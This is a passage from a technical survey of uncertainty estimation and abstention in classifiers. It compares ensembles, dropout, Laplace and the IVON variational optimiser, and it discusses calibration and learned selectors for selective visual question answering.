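Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights, so the methods differ mainly in how they pick the w_m.

Here is a made-up case with two classes and three networks. The numbers are the probabilities of class 1.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
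| Input B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Network 1 alone gives both inputs the same confidence, so no correction to that number can separate them. The average confidence is much higher for input A, because network 3 gives the other class a higher probability on input B.

Suppose all three networks give an input C a probability of 0.70, so that its average equals input B's but without the disagreement. If the three networks represented the posterior well, both predictions would have a 70% chance of being right, and there would be no reason to answer one and refuse the other. Disagreement adds information beyond the average only when the sampled weights represent the posterior badly, for instance because they are too alike. Scores that subtract a penalty for variance, which come up again with visual question answering, rely on this extra information.

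### Deep ensembles, dropout and Laplace

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of M networks, each trained separately from different random initial weights. M is often five. Training and prediction take M times as much computation as for one network, and storage takes M times as much space. The procedure is defined without a posterior, but Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, describe an ensemble as a distribution that puts all its probability on M points in weight space.

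Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Normally all units are active once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random after training, runs each input through the network K times, and averages the K predictions.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the final weights ŵ. The covariance is the inverse of H, the matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves around ŵ. The distribution is wide where the loss is flat, because the weights can vary a lot there without fitting the data much worse. For a ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, the full matrix would have about 655 trillion entries, so practical versions simplify H or apply the method only to the last layer.

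With two classes we can see what this averaging does to the confidence. If the gap between the logits has mean d and variance v across the sampled weights, then approximately

average confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / √(1 + πv/8)))

The square root acts as a temperature that depends on the input. At d = 3, the confidence is 0.95 if v = 0 and about 0.79 if v = 10. Differences in variance can therefore change how two inputs rank by confidence, which an ordinary temperature never does in a two-class problem.

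### Variational learning and the IVON optimiser

Dropout, Laplace and deep ensembles all train networks by minimising an ordinary loss. Variational learning trains the distribution itself. The usual choice gives each weight its own normal distribution, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ, so the method learns two numbers per weight. With N training examples, it minimises

L(q) = λ · E_q[ average training loss ] + KL( q ‖ p )

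Here q is the learned distribution, p is the prior, and λ is usually N. The expected loss favours weights that fit the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the prior and prevents σ from shrinking to zero.

A single weight shows how they balance. Suppose the average loss has curvature h around m, so that spreading the weight by σ raises the expected loss by hσ²/2. With a normal prior of variance s², the parts of L that depend on σ are

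N · hσ²/2 + σ²/(2s²) − ln σ

which are smallest at σ² = 1/(N·h + 1/s²). A weight that strongly affects the loss gets a narrow distribution, and so does any weight when there is a lot of data.

Early methods updated m and σ by ordinary gradient descent and did not scale to large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list noisy gradients and poor priors among the suspected causes. Their optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), instead estimates the curvature and computes σ from it. Each training step works as follows, separately for every weight:

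1. Draw a weight θ from the normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and compute the gradient ĝ of the loss on a small batch.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ · (θ − m)/σ².
3. Update a running average g of the gradients and a running average h of the curvatures.
4. Move the mean: m ← m − α · (g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ the weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights that here plays the part of the prior.
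5. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

Early in training, step 4 also corrects g for having started at zero. The estimate in step 2 works because a curved loss pushes a displaced weight back towards the minimum. If the gradient at θ is a + h(θ − m), multiplying it by (θ − m)/σ² and averaging over the draws gives exactly h. Step 5 is the formula from the one-weight example, with δ = 1/(N·s²).

A single estimate ĥ can be negative, which could make h + δ negative and σ meaningless. IVON prevents this by adding a term to the running average. If ρ is the weight given to the new estimate and u = ρ(ĥ − h)/(h + δ), the update multiplies h + δ by 1 + u + u²/2. This factor is always at least one half, so h + δ stays positive.

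IVON needs one gradient per step, like the standard optimiser Adam, and Shen and colleagues report nearly identical training times for the two. For their main results, they average predictions over 64 draws of the weights, which requires 64 passes through the network. An operator can instead use the mean weights alone, which requires only one pass.

| Method | Training | Storage | Passes per input |
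|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M networks | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | One network | K |
| Laplace | One run, then a curvature estimate | One network and its curvature | K, or one with an approximate formula |
| IVON | About the same as one Adam run | Two numbers per weight | K, or one with the means alone |

### Calibrating an averaged prediction

Averaged probabilities can still be overconfident or underconfident, so temperature scaling remains useful. An ensemble has no single set of logits, so temperature scaling instead divides the logarithms of its averaged probabilities p̄_k by the temperature T. The corrected probability of class k is then proportional to p̄_k^(1/T).

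The operator can fit a temperature to each member before averaging or one temperature to the average. A short argument favours the average. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean confidence of its members:

max_k p̄_k ≤ (1/M) · Σ_m max_k p_k(w_m)

If every member of an ensemble is perfectly calibrated, each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the ensemble's average confidence is at most the average of those accuracies. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so such an ensemble is usually underconfident. For example, five calibrated members that are each right 80% of the time might form an ensemble that is right 84% of the time, with an average confidence of at most 0.80. Its ECE is then at least 0.04, even though its members are perfectly calibrated.

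Shen and colleagues tested ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. A single IVON model had an accuracy of 92.7% and an ECE of 0.008. Combining five of them raised the accuracy to 94.4%, but the ECE rose to 0.029. Averaging predictions cannot raise mean confidence above the members' average, so if the five members resembled the single models, the ensemble was underconfident by at least 0.009. For networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ECE fell from 0.040 for one network to 0.014 for an ensemble of five. These networks were probably overconfident, and averaging reduced their confidence. An uncorrected ensemble can therefore be well calibrated only because averaging happens to offset its members' overconfidence.

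Temperatures applied before averaging have another use, because they can reorder inputs even with two classes. In this example, three members share one temperature, and each gap is the logit of class 1 minus that of class 2.

| | Gaps | Average confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input D | 1, 1, 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Input E | 6, 6, −1 | 0.755 | 0.706 |

At low temperatures, each member assigns nearly all its probability to one class, and the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that predict the same class as the ensemble. At high temperatures, ranking inputs by confidence approaches ranking them by the size of the average logit gap, so a few members with very large gaps can outweigh the rest. An operator could choose the shared member temperature with the lowest AURC on held-out data, then fit a second temperature to calibrate the averaged probabilities.

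### What a fair comparison requires

A paper can make a Bayesian method look good by comparing it with a badly calibrated ordinary network, even when fitting a single temperature to that network would have removed much of the difference. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare methods by their log-likelihood at each method's best temperature. They split the test set into random halves, fit the temperature on one half and measure the log-likelihood on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this five times.

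On three of the network designs tested, conventional networks in most cases matched networks that used variational inference, the Laplace approximation or dropout once each had its own temperature. Test-time augmentation, which gives each ensemble member a different random crop of the image, improved the accuracy of deep ensembles on ImageNet but lowered their log-likelihood before temperature scaling. After scaling, it improved both.

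Ashukha and colleagues also object to comparing different models by their AUROC for detecting errors, because each model makes different errors, so the detection task differs too. For example, if a single network makes ten predictions and its errors are at confidence ranks 4 and 10, its AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. An ensemble that keeps the same order but corrects the error at rank 10 has an AUROC of 3/9, or 0.33, because it removed the error that was easiest to detect. Yet its selective risk is the same at nine coverages and lower at full coverage.

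To evaluate abstention, researchers should compare the risk-coverage curves of whole systems and tune the single network's confidence score too. Otherwise they could credit Bayesian averaging with a gain that tuning alone would have produced.

### How well IVON predicts and calibrates

In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared ten methods on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-20 networks. The results here cover eight of them and the combination of five IVON models. The ECEs appear to be uncorrected. Bayes by Backprop is an older variational method, SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights visited during training, and AdamW is a common variant of Adam.

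| Method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.04 | 0.589 | 0.074 |
| SGD | 91.86 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace, last layer | 91.52 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.45 | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.71 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.57 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
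| Five IVON models | 94.37 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON has the best accuracy and likelihood of the methods that train a single model. The deep ensemble is better on both, and it takes five times as much training but far fewer passes per input. Dropout has the same ECE as IVON but is almost a percentage point less accurate, which is another reason not to choose a method by ECE.

Results on larger problems separate the effect of IVON's training from the effect of averaging, because Shen and colleagues also tested the means alone:

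| Network and dataset | ECE, SGD | ECE, IVON means | ECE, IVON with 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| PreResNet-110, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |

For three of the five networks, the means alone are calibrated about as badly as the SGD network, or worse, and averaging removes most of the calibration error. For PreResNet-110 on Tiny-ImageNet, however, nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from training. Training also accounted for the larger part of the accuracy gain on most of these networks. The full method beat SGD by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, while averaging added only 0.2 to 0.6 points to the accuracy of the means.

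Shen and colleagues suggest that IVON improves accuracy partly by finding flat minima, since random draws of the weights penalise solutions where a small change in the weights raises the loss. That would connect it to the flat-minima training of Zhu and colleagues, which improved both calibration and error detection. The main results for IVON on ordinary test images show better accuracy and calibration, but they include no risk-coverage curves, so they do not show how well the classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

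IVON doesn't work well with batch normalisation, which many image networks use. IVON also requires training or fine-tuning the network.

### Whether ensembles improve abstention

In 2025, Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods for abstention on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, using a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. The methods were the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a single network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training. The ensembles reduced the selective classification gap most, while temperature scaling hardly changed it.

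Their explanation is that averaging reorders the predictions. It surely does, but their measure, E-AURC, also tends to fall when a classifier makes fewer mistakes. The formula for AUGRC shows roughly how much accuracy can contribute. If a network has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.87, its AUGRC is 0.056. Raising the accuracy to 78% with the same AUROC lowers the AUGRC to 0.047. Without the extra accuracy, the AUROC would have to rise to 0.92 to achieve the same reduction.

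In another experiment, they tried to isolate how well confidence ranks predictions. For each method, they trained a second model to predict from a ResNet-18's internal features whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-100, this model increasingly outperformed the confidence of ordinary and temperature-scaled networks as training went on, but it was almost no better than the ensemble's confidence. On Stanford Cars, the ensemble was the only method whose confidence the second model consistently failed to improve on.

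This apparently strong evidence for better ranking has two problems. The plot shows the change in the second model's advantage since the first epoch of training, and an advantage can stay constant without being zero. For the ensemble, the second model also received the average of the members' features. Nothing makes independently trained networks store the same information in the same position, so averaging may have scrambled the features that could reveal a mistake.

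Rabanser and Papernot also tested a language model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Their ensemble was five copies fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It improved both calibration and ranking, while temperature scaling improved only calibration. But the single-model baseline appears not to have been fine-tuned, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from fine-tuning.

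Jaeger and colleagues (2023) ran a large comparison of confidence scores. Rabanser and Papernot summarise the result as showing that the plain MSP is often hard to beat, even with more elaborate scores. This is compatible with the finding that averaging helps, because an ensemble's confidence is usually also an MSP, computed from averaged probabilities.

### A better posterior, or just better averages

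On the Bayesian reading, these methods work because they come closer to the true posterior. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) offers some theoretical support. It analyses a two-class network with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer, in the limit where the data and the network grow together. It compares the ordinary classifier and its Laplace approximation with empirical Bayes, which averages over the posterior of the last layer and chooses the prior strength that best explains the training labels. Empirical Bayes was well calibrated even with many more parameters than data, although it had a higher error rate.

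The same analysis is less encouraging for abstention. In that limit, the variance from the posterior is the same for every input, so the Laplace correction lowers all confidences by the same rule and keeps their order. The risk-coverage curve therefore doesn't change. Empirical Bayes can change the order only because its average weights differ from the ordinary ones. In real networks, averaging helps abstention to the extent that the averaged networks disagree more about some inputs than others.

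A competing explanation is that averaging any diverse, accurate predictions helps, whether or not they come from a posterior. Most of the evidence comes from Ashukha and colleagues, who scored each method by how many networks a deep ensemble would need to match its log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Many popular methods needed dozens of samples to equal an ensemble of a few networks. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference did worst, behind methods that collect several sets of weights along one training run.

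Test-time augmentation is a clearer example, because it can average predictions over random crops of the image while the weights stay fixed. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues found that one network with augmentation came close to a plain deep ensemble that used the same number of forward passes. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference with augmentation performed about as well as a single augmented network, so these approximate posteriors added little beyond the benefit of augmentation. The study predates IVON, so a better variational method might add more.

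Gains in uncertainty estimation are hard to separate from gains in accuracy. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, calibrated log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a method that ranks well on one will nearly always rank well on the other. The same may be true of methods with a built-in option to abstain, since *Towards Better Selective Classification*, by Feng and colleagues, traces the success of the best of them to a better classifier.

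Still, the success of deep ensembles can be partly explained in Bayesian terms. The loss of a large network has many separate minima, and a true posterior would spread over them. Five networks trained from different starting points reach several minima, whereas a normal distribution around one solution covers only its neighbourhood. A NeurIPS competition in 2021 scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, computed on hundreds of specialised processors. According to Shen and colleagues, an early version of IVON won both tracks with an ensemble of several independently trained models.

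Separating the readings would require comparing the risk-coverage curves of an ensemble and a single network of equal accuracy, with both confidence scores tuned for abstention. None of these studies makes that comparison. There is good evidence that averaging produces a better selective classifier, but only weak evidence that it does so through a better posterior. An operator with one trained network can start with a tuned score and test-time augmentation, which need no retraining, and then check on held-out data whether an ensemble adds enough to justify training four more networks.

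## Abstention in visual question answering

A visual question answering system gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. One proposed use is helping people with visual impairments, who often cannot check an answer themselves, so a wrong answer can be worse for them than no answer. Whitehead and colleagues brought selective prediction to this task in 2022. Later studies used their data split and metrics, so we can compare calibration, Bayesian averaging and learned confidence scores on the same questions.

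### Scoring against ten annotators

Most research on abstention in visual question answering uses VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, with answers from ten people for each question. Networks usually pick from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, so the task is classification.

People word their answers differently, so the scoring rule gives partial credit. It leaves out each annotator in turn, counts how many of the other nine gave the network's answer, and averages

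min(matches / 3, 1)

over the ten cases. An answer earns 0.3 if one annotator gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. Selective risk is the average of 1 minus this credit over the answered questions.

An answer that three annotators gave adds 0.1 to the total error, ten times the average error per answer that a 1% risk limit allows. To stay within that limit, a system has to give mostly answers on which at least four annotators agreed. CLIP-ViL, a network with an accuracy of 70.0%, could answer at most 65.7% of the questions at 1% risk, even with a perfect ordering of its answers. If every answer were either right or wrong, it could answer 70.7%. Effective reliability is more lenient because it penalises only answers that no annotator gave.

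Two answers to the same question can both earn full credit, so the networks are usually trained with a separate sigmoid output for each answer, using the credit that answer earns as the target. An ideally trained output would equal that answer's expected credit, which is also the ideal score for deciding which questions to answer.

### Calibration and a learned selector

Whitehead and colleagues trained their networks on VQAv2's 443,757 training questions. They divided the validation questions into 86,138 for fitting confidence scores, 21,878 for choosing thresholds and 106,338 for testing, with no image in more than one part. They compared three scores: the MSP, the MSP after vector scaling, and the output of a small second network they call Selector.

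Selector is a learned correctness head. It takes as input the classifier's answer logits and internal representations of the image, the question and the two combined. Its few layers are trained to predict the answer's accuracy score from these inputs, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

These are the shares of questions that each 2022 system could answer at 1% risk, in percent:

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Vector scaling | Selector | Perfect ordering |
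|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 60.3 |
| ViLBERT | 67.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 63.0 |
| VisualBERT | 68.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 64.0 |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 65.7 |

Vector scaling helped all four networks, and Selector helped more. For CLIP-ViL, Selector's lead over vector scaling was about 3 points, and each method had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over ten training runs. Selector's advantage almost disappeared at looser risk limits. At 20% risk, CLIP-ViL could answer 82.3% of the questions with the MSP and 82.7% with Selector.

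Whitehead and colleagues did not test temperature scaling because they said it never changes the ranking of inputs by confidence. That is true for sigmoid outputs, but they applied a softmax at test time, and with thousands of possible answers, temperature scaling can change the ranking. Their results therefore do not show whether a well-chosen temperature would have matched vector scaling.

Training with sigmoids and then applying a softmax may also have made the MSP worse. Suppose the top answer has a logit of 2 and the other 3,128 have logits of −6. The sigmoid gives the top answer 0.88, but the softmax gives it only 0.49 because the other answers' small contributions add up. This may be one reason vector scaling only reduced CLIP-ViL's ECE from 0.197 to 0.152.

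### What the selector needs to see

Whitehead and colleagues also trained Selector on different inputs, in single runs with CLIP-ViL. At 1% risk, it could answer almost no questions when given only the image or only the question, 5.1% when given only the answer logits, and 13.3% when given only the combined representation of image and question. The same network's MSP reached 3.3%. The logits therefore seem to lose much of the information about which answers are wrong, which fits Rabanser and Papernot's finding that calibrators improve the ranking only if they can use internal features.

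Training Selector to predict partial credit also gave higher coverage at 1% risk (12.9%) than training it only to classify answers as right or wrong (6.5%). A yes-or-no label does not distinguish an answer with a credit of 0.3 from one with 0.9, and that difference is large at such a low risk limit.

Synonyms may explain some of Selector's advantage over the MSP. If a network divides its probability between "sunny" and "clear", its maximum softmax probability is low even though either answer would be acceptable. Selector can learn that such answers are interchangeable.

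Training CLIP-ViL itself on the 86,138 questions used to train Selector raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 70.5%, but with MSP it could answer only 6.6% of questions at 1% risk, about half as many as with Selector. The extra training data worked better than Selector only at loose risk limits such as 20%.

### Learning from peers

Holding questions back gives a selector mistakes to learn from, but leaves the classifier with less data. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, avoid the trade-off as follows:

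1. Divide all the training questions into ten parts that share no images.
2. Train ten peer networks, each on nine of the parts.
3. Have each peer answer the part it has not seen, and record the credit it earns on each question.
4. Train the final classifier on all ten parts.
5. Train the selector on all ten parts too, using the final classifier's features as input and the peers' credits as targets.

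The peers' mistakes serve as estimates of those the final classifier would make on new questions. If a similar network answered a question incorrectly without having trained on it, the final classifier would probably do poorly on similar questions. The finished system needs only the final classifier and its selector to run.

The tests used CLIP-ViL and two sizes of OFA, a network that writes its answer word by word but can only produce answers from a fixed list. This is the coverage at 1% risk, in percent:

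| How the selector learned | CLIP-ViL | OFA-Base | OFA-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selector, highest answer probability | 5.5 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| From held-out questions | 15.8 | 23.8 | 30.9 |
| From the classifier's mistakes on its own training questions | 6.5 | 26.6 | 31.5 |
| From the peers' mistakes | 18.4 | 27.7 | 32.9 |

Training the selector on the classifier's own training questions failed almost completely for CLIP-ViL. CLIP-ViL scored higher than OFA-Base on those questions (87.4% versus 82.9%) but lower on new ones. Dancette and colleagues suggest that CLIP-ViL had overfitted, so the selector was trained on a misleading sample of the classifier's mistakes.

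The paper's main result is that coverage at 1% risk rose from 15.8% to 32.9%. Most of that increase comes from replacing CLIP-ViL with OFA-Large, which reached 30.9% with a conventionally trained selector. Learning from peers added between 2 and 4 points and required ten extra training runs. For OFA-Base, two peers did nearly as well as ten (27.6% against 27.7%), so the method can use much less compute.

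A selector can also learn from far less data. OFA-Base's selector still reached 22.6% coverage when trained on 5% of the questions. Training the classifier and selector together gave much lower coverage than training them one after the other (16.0% against 26.6%), though accuracy hardly changed.

### Variational learning on image questions

Selectors leave the classifier unchanged and add a component. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) instead change the training to make the network's own confidence more useful. They replace the usual AdamW optimiser with IVON and average the predictions from 64 draws of the weights.

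The experiments used three fine-tuned networks: ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3, which came close to the best published accuracy on VQAv2. BEiT-3 was also tested on NLVR2, where the network decides whether a statement about photographs is true. All results are averages over three training runs.

Variational learning hardly changed accuracy on VQAv2. BEiT-3 large reached 78.9% with variational learning and 78.6% with AdamW. Variational learning improved abstention more, especially at low risk. At 0.5% risk, BEiT-3 large could answer 21.6% of the questions with AdamW, 25.3% with Monte Carlo dropout and 28.1% with variational learning. Dropout and variational learning both used 64 passes per question.

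Comparing the intermediate versions shows where the gain came from. These are the coverages at 0.5% risk on VQAv2, in percent:

| Version | ViLT | BEiT-3 base | BEiT-3 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5.0 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| Variational, mean weights only | 6.8 | 14.1 | 25.3 |
| Variational, average of 64 draws | 13.4 | 17.2 | 27.1 |
| The same, minus the standard deviation | 13.8 | 18.1 | 28.1 |

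For BEiT-3 large, more than half of the gain comes from training alone and requires only a single pass. For ViLT, most of the gain comes from averaging, but the ViLT version also used dropout at test time, so the gain cannot be attributed to variational sampling alone.

The gain was also uneven across question types. At an overall risk of 1%, the AdamW version of BEiT-3 large answered 56% of yes-or-no questions, 6.5% of number questions and 20% of the rest. Variational learning raised these figures to 59%, 13% and 27%, so most of the additional answers went to harder questions. A person who mainly asks how many objects are in front of them would still rarely get an answer. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about video and sound, warns that abstention can limit access to information if it falls mostly on certain users or kinds of input.

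### Subtracting the standard deviation

The last row of the table uses a new confidence score. Let μ be the average probability of the predicted answer over the 64 draws, and σ the standard deviation of that probability. The score is

g(x) = μ − σ

The network still predicts the answer with the highest average, so only the ranking changes. For example, an answer with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 scores 0.85. It ranks below one with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which scores 0.88.

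Wieczorek and colleagues interpret the score as a cautious estimate. If the probability followed a normal distribution across draws, it would exceed μ − σ about 84% of the time. This figure is approximate because probabilities can't exceed 1, so those near 1 can't be normally distributed.

The penalty can strongly affect the order of the most confident answers, because differences in σ among them can outweigh differences in μ. A number between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a standard deviation of at most √(μ(1 − μ)). At μ = 0.99 this is about 0.10, ten times the distance from 0.99 to 1.

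That may be why the penalty helped mainly at low risk. Across both datasets, it outperformed plain averaging in 19 of the 20 low-risk or high-cost comparisons. Most gains on VQAv2 were about a point or less, but on NLVR2 the penalty raised coverage at 0.5% risk by about 5 points for both sizes of BEiT-3. At 5% risk, neither score was clearly better. Both scores use the same networks, so differences between training runs cannot explain the pattern.

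If the draws represent the posterior well, disagreement between them adds nothing to the average. The improvement therefore suggests that the learned distribution is imperfect but that its spread still helps identify mistakes. The penalty did not systematically help with dropout, and Wieczorek and colleagues speculate that this is because dropout does not learn its distribution.

Subtracting σ also makes the score too low to read as a probability, so they use μ to measure calibration and μ − σ to decide when to abstain.

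### What calibration adds

NLVR2 has only two possible answers, so temperature scaling cannot change how the questions rank by confidence. In Wieczorek and colleagues' results for BEiT-3 base trained with AdamW, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.059 to 0.011, but coverage at 1% risk stayed at 11.6%. Every other abstention figure for that network was also identical to the last digit.

Temperature scaling also changed which method looked best calibrated. On BEiT-3 base, dropout had a lower ECE than variational learning before scaling (0.016 against 0.031) but a higher one afterwards (0.011 against 0.009). Variational learning had better coverage at 1% risk both before and after scaling, at 23.4% against 16.0%.

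Wieczorek and colleagues did not try vector scaling on NLVR2 because they considered it equivalent to temperature scaling when the two answers are equally common. This holds only if the network also favors neither answer. If it predicted "true" too often, an offset could correct that and would change how examples rank by confidence.

On VQAv2, the networks use sigmoid outputs, so a temperature again preserves the order, but vector scaling can change it. Vector scaling increased coverage at 0.5% and 1% risk for every combination of network and method. These are the results at 0.5%, in percent:

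| Network | AdamW | AdamW, calibrated | Variational | Variational, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 5.0 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| BEiT-3 base | 10.4 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 18.7 |
| BEiT-3 large | 21.6 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |

AdamW gained more from calibration than variational learning did. For BEiT-3 large, calibrating both reduced the gap between them from 6.5 points to 4.5. Calibration, which takes little compute, could therefore provide about a third of variational learning's apparent advantage. The rest remained, so variational learning did more than improve calibration.

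The benefit was less consistent for effective reliability at an error cost of 100. Vector scaling improved 10 of the 12 results, but the score for variational BEiT-3 large fell from 23.2% to 22.9%. Unlike the coverage figures, effective reliability depends on a threshold chosen on validation data.

### Where other methods do better

Using only the mean weights requires only one forward pass but does not always improve on AdamW. For BEiT-3 large on NLVR2, the mean weights were slightly more accurate than AdamW, but their coverage at 1% risk was lower (31.1% against 41.1%) and their ECE was worse (0.062 against 0.041). Averaging 64 draws and subtracting σ raised coverage to 49.2%, so the benefit on this task depended on the extra passes.

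An ensemble of three AdamW networks is a strong competitor. It needs three training runs but only three passes per question. This table compares the main options for BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, with coverage in percent:

| Method | Passes | At 0.5% risk | At 1% risk | At 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 21.63 | 32.15 | 63.19 |
| AdamW with vector scaling | 1 | 25.10 | 34.52 | 63.34 |
| Variational, mean weights | 1 | 25.32 | 35.35 | 64.83 |
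| Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 25.28 | 34.52 | 63.00 |
| Three AdamW networks | 3 | 26.50 | 36.95 | 66.25 |
| Variational, 64 draws | 64 | 28.13 | 37.05 | 64.68 |
| AdamW with Selector | 1 | 31.67 | 39.53 | 65.31 |

The ensemble was best at 5% risk, tied with the 64 variational draws at 1% and did worse than them at 0.5%. On NLVR2, it did better than variational learning at all three risk limits with both sizes of BEiT-3. With BEiT-3 large at 1% risk, the ensemble could answer 53.2% of the questions and variational learning 49.2%. Variational learning is more attractive when there is enough compute to run one network many times but not to train several.

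Selector had the highest coverage at both low limits, using only one pass of the main network. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the network with Selector had an accuracy of 79.5%, while the plain AdamW network had 78.6%. Selector cannot change an answer, so the underlying networks must have been different, and the more accurate one would probably have had higher coverage even without Selector. The same problem affects the results for BEiT-3 base, where Selector was ahead by about 2 points at 1% risk.

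A selector also needs labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes and a second round of training, whereas variational learning produces confidence scores directly. The two could be combined by giving the selector a variational network's features or its σ. Wieczorek and colleagues suggested adding a selector to a variational network but did not test it.

The choice of training settings may have favoured variational learning. For BEiT-3, Wieczorek and colleagues mostly used AdamW settings from the original BEiT-3 paper, but they searched for good IVON settings themselves. They did choose the stopping point the same way for both, by average coverage at risks from 1% to 5%. As training continued, coverage at very low risk declined first, then coverage at higher risk, and finally accuracy. Stopping when accuracy peaks may therefore give a worse selective classifier than stopping earlier.

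### How noisy the low-risk results are

At 0.5% risk, a model needs 199 fully correct answers for each completely wrong one. ViLT with AdamW answered about 5,350 test questions (5.0%) at this limit, so it could give only 27 wrong answers. BEiT-3 large answered about 23,000 and could give 115 wrong answers, so its result is more reliable.

Smaller datasets make the problem much worse. On a test set of 7,000 questions, a coverage of 6.4% would mean about 450 answers, of which only two could be wrong. Wieczorek and colleagues found results stable only down to a risk of about 0.5% and up to an error cost of about 100. Even within that range, effective reliability at a cost of 100 was very noisy on NLVR2. The 5-point gains from subtracting σ on that dataset are therefore less certain than the smaller gains on VQAv2.

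Coverage at 1% risk can be unstable even on a large test set. Dancette and colleagues found that adding 86,138 training questions raised OFA-Base's accuracy by only 0.3 points but increased its coverage at 1% risk without a selector from 3.5% to 14.9%. For OFA-Large, the same change reduced coverage from 20.6% to 16.3%. Coverage at 5% risk changed by less than a point for both models. When a risk-coverage curve stays close to 1% risk over a wide range of coverage, a few confident mistakes can greatly change where it crosses that level.

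Wrong labels could also distort these results, because a correct answer that no annotator gave counts as a confident mistake. Whitehead and colleagues checked their systems' answers by hand, using thresholds chosen for an error penalty of 100, and found that about 93% of the answers marked completely wrong really were wrong. Most of the others were correct answers missing from the annotations or different wordings, such as a plural instead of a singular. Correcting for these raised the score of CLIP-ViL with Selector from 8.7% to 9.3% and did not change the ranking of the methods.

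### Newer selectors

Recent selectors use more evidence than a classifier's final features. *SIEVES* (2026) works with models that zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning about a question. Its selector takes the cropped regions and the written reasoning as input. It scores whether the answer seems correct, whether the model zoomed in on the right region, and whether the crop supports the answer. The confidence score is a weighted sum of the three. If a model answers a question about a shop sign after zooming in on the wrong shop, the selector could detect the mistake even if the answer sounds plausible.

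*Knowing When to Answer* extends abstention to questions that require both sound and video and have a fixed list of possible answers. Its method, Adaptive Confidence Refinement, combines confidence estimates differently depending on the input. It can still fail when the sound and video conflict or when the answer depends on subtle timing, because the main network and the selector can both miss the conflict or the timing.

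## Abstention in models that generate their answers

The networks covered so far choose from a fixed list of classes, so every possible answer has its own probability. A language or vision-language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no list of complete answers with probabilities that add up to 1, and several wordings can be equally right. To make such a model abstain, an operator first has to build a confidence score.

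### What token probabilities leave out

The most direct score is the probability of the text itself. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the input and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is their product:

P(answer) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(a_n | a₁, …, a_{n−1})

The probability of a generated text measures confidence in its wording. Suppose a model asked about a photograph would write "sofa" with probability 0.45, "couch" with 0.40 and "chair" with 0.15. "Sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 0.85. On another question, the model would write "dog" with probability 0.60 and "wolf" with 0.40. Ranking the answers by text probability puts "dog" above "sofa", although the meaning of "sofa" has the higher probability.

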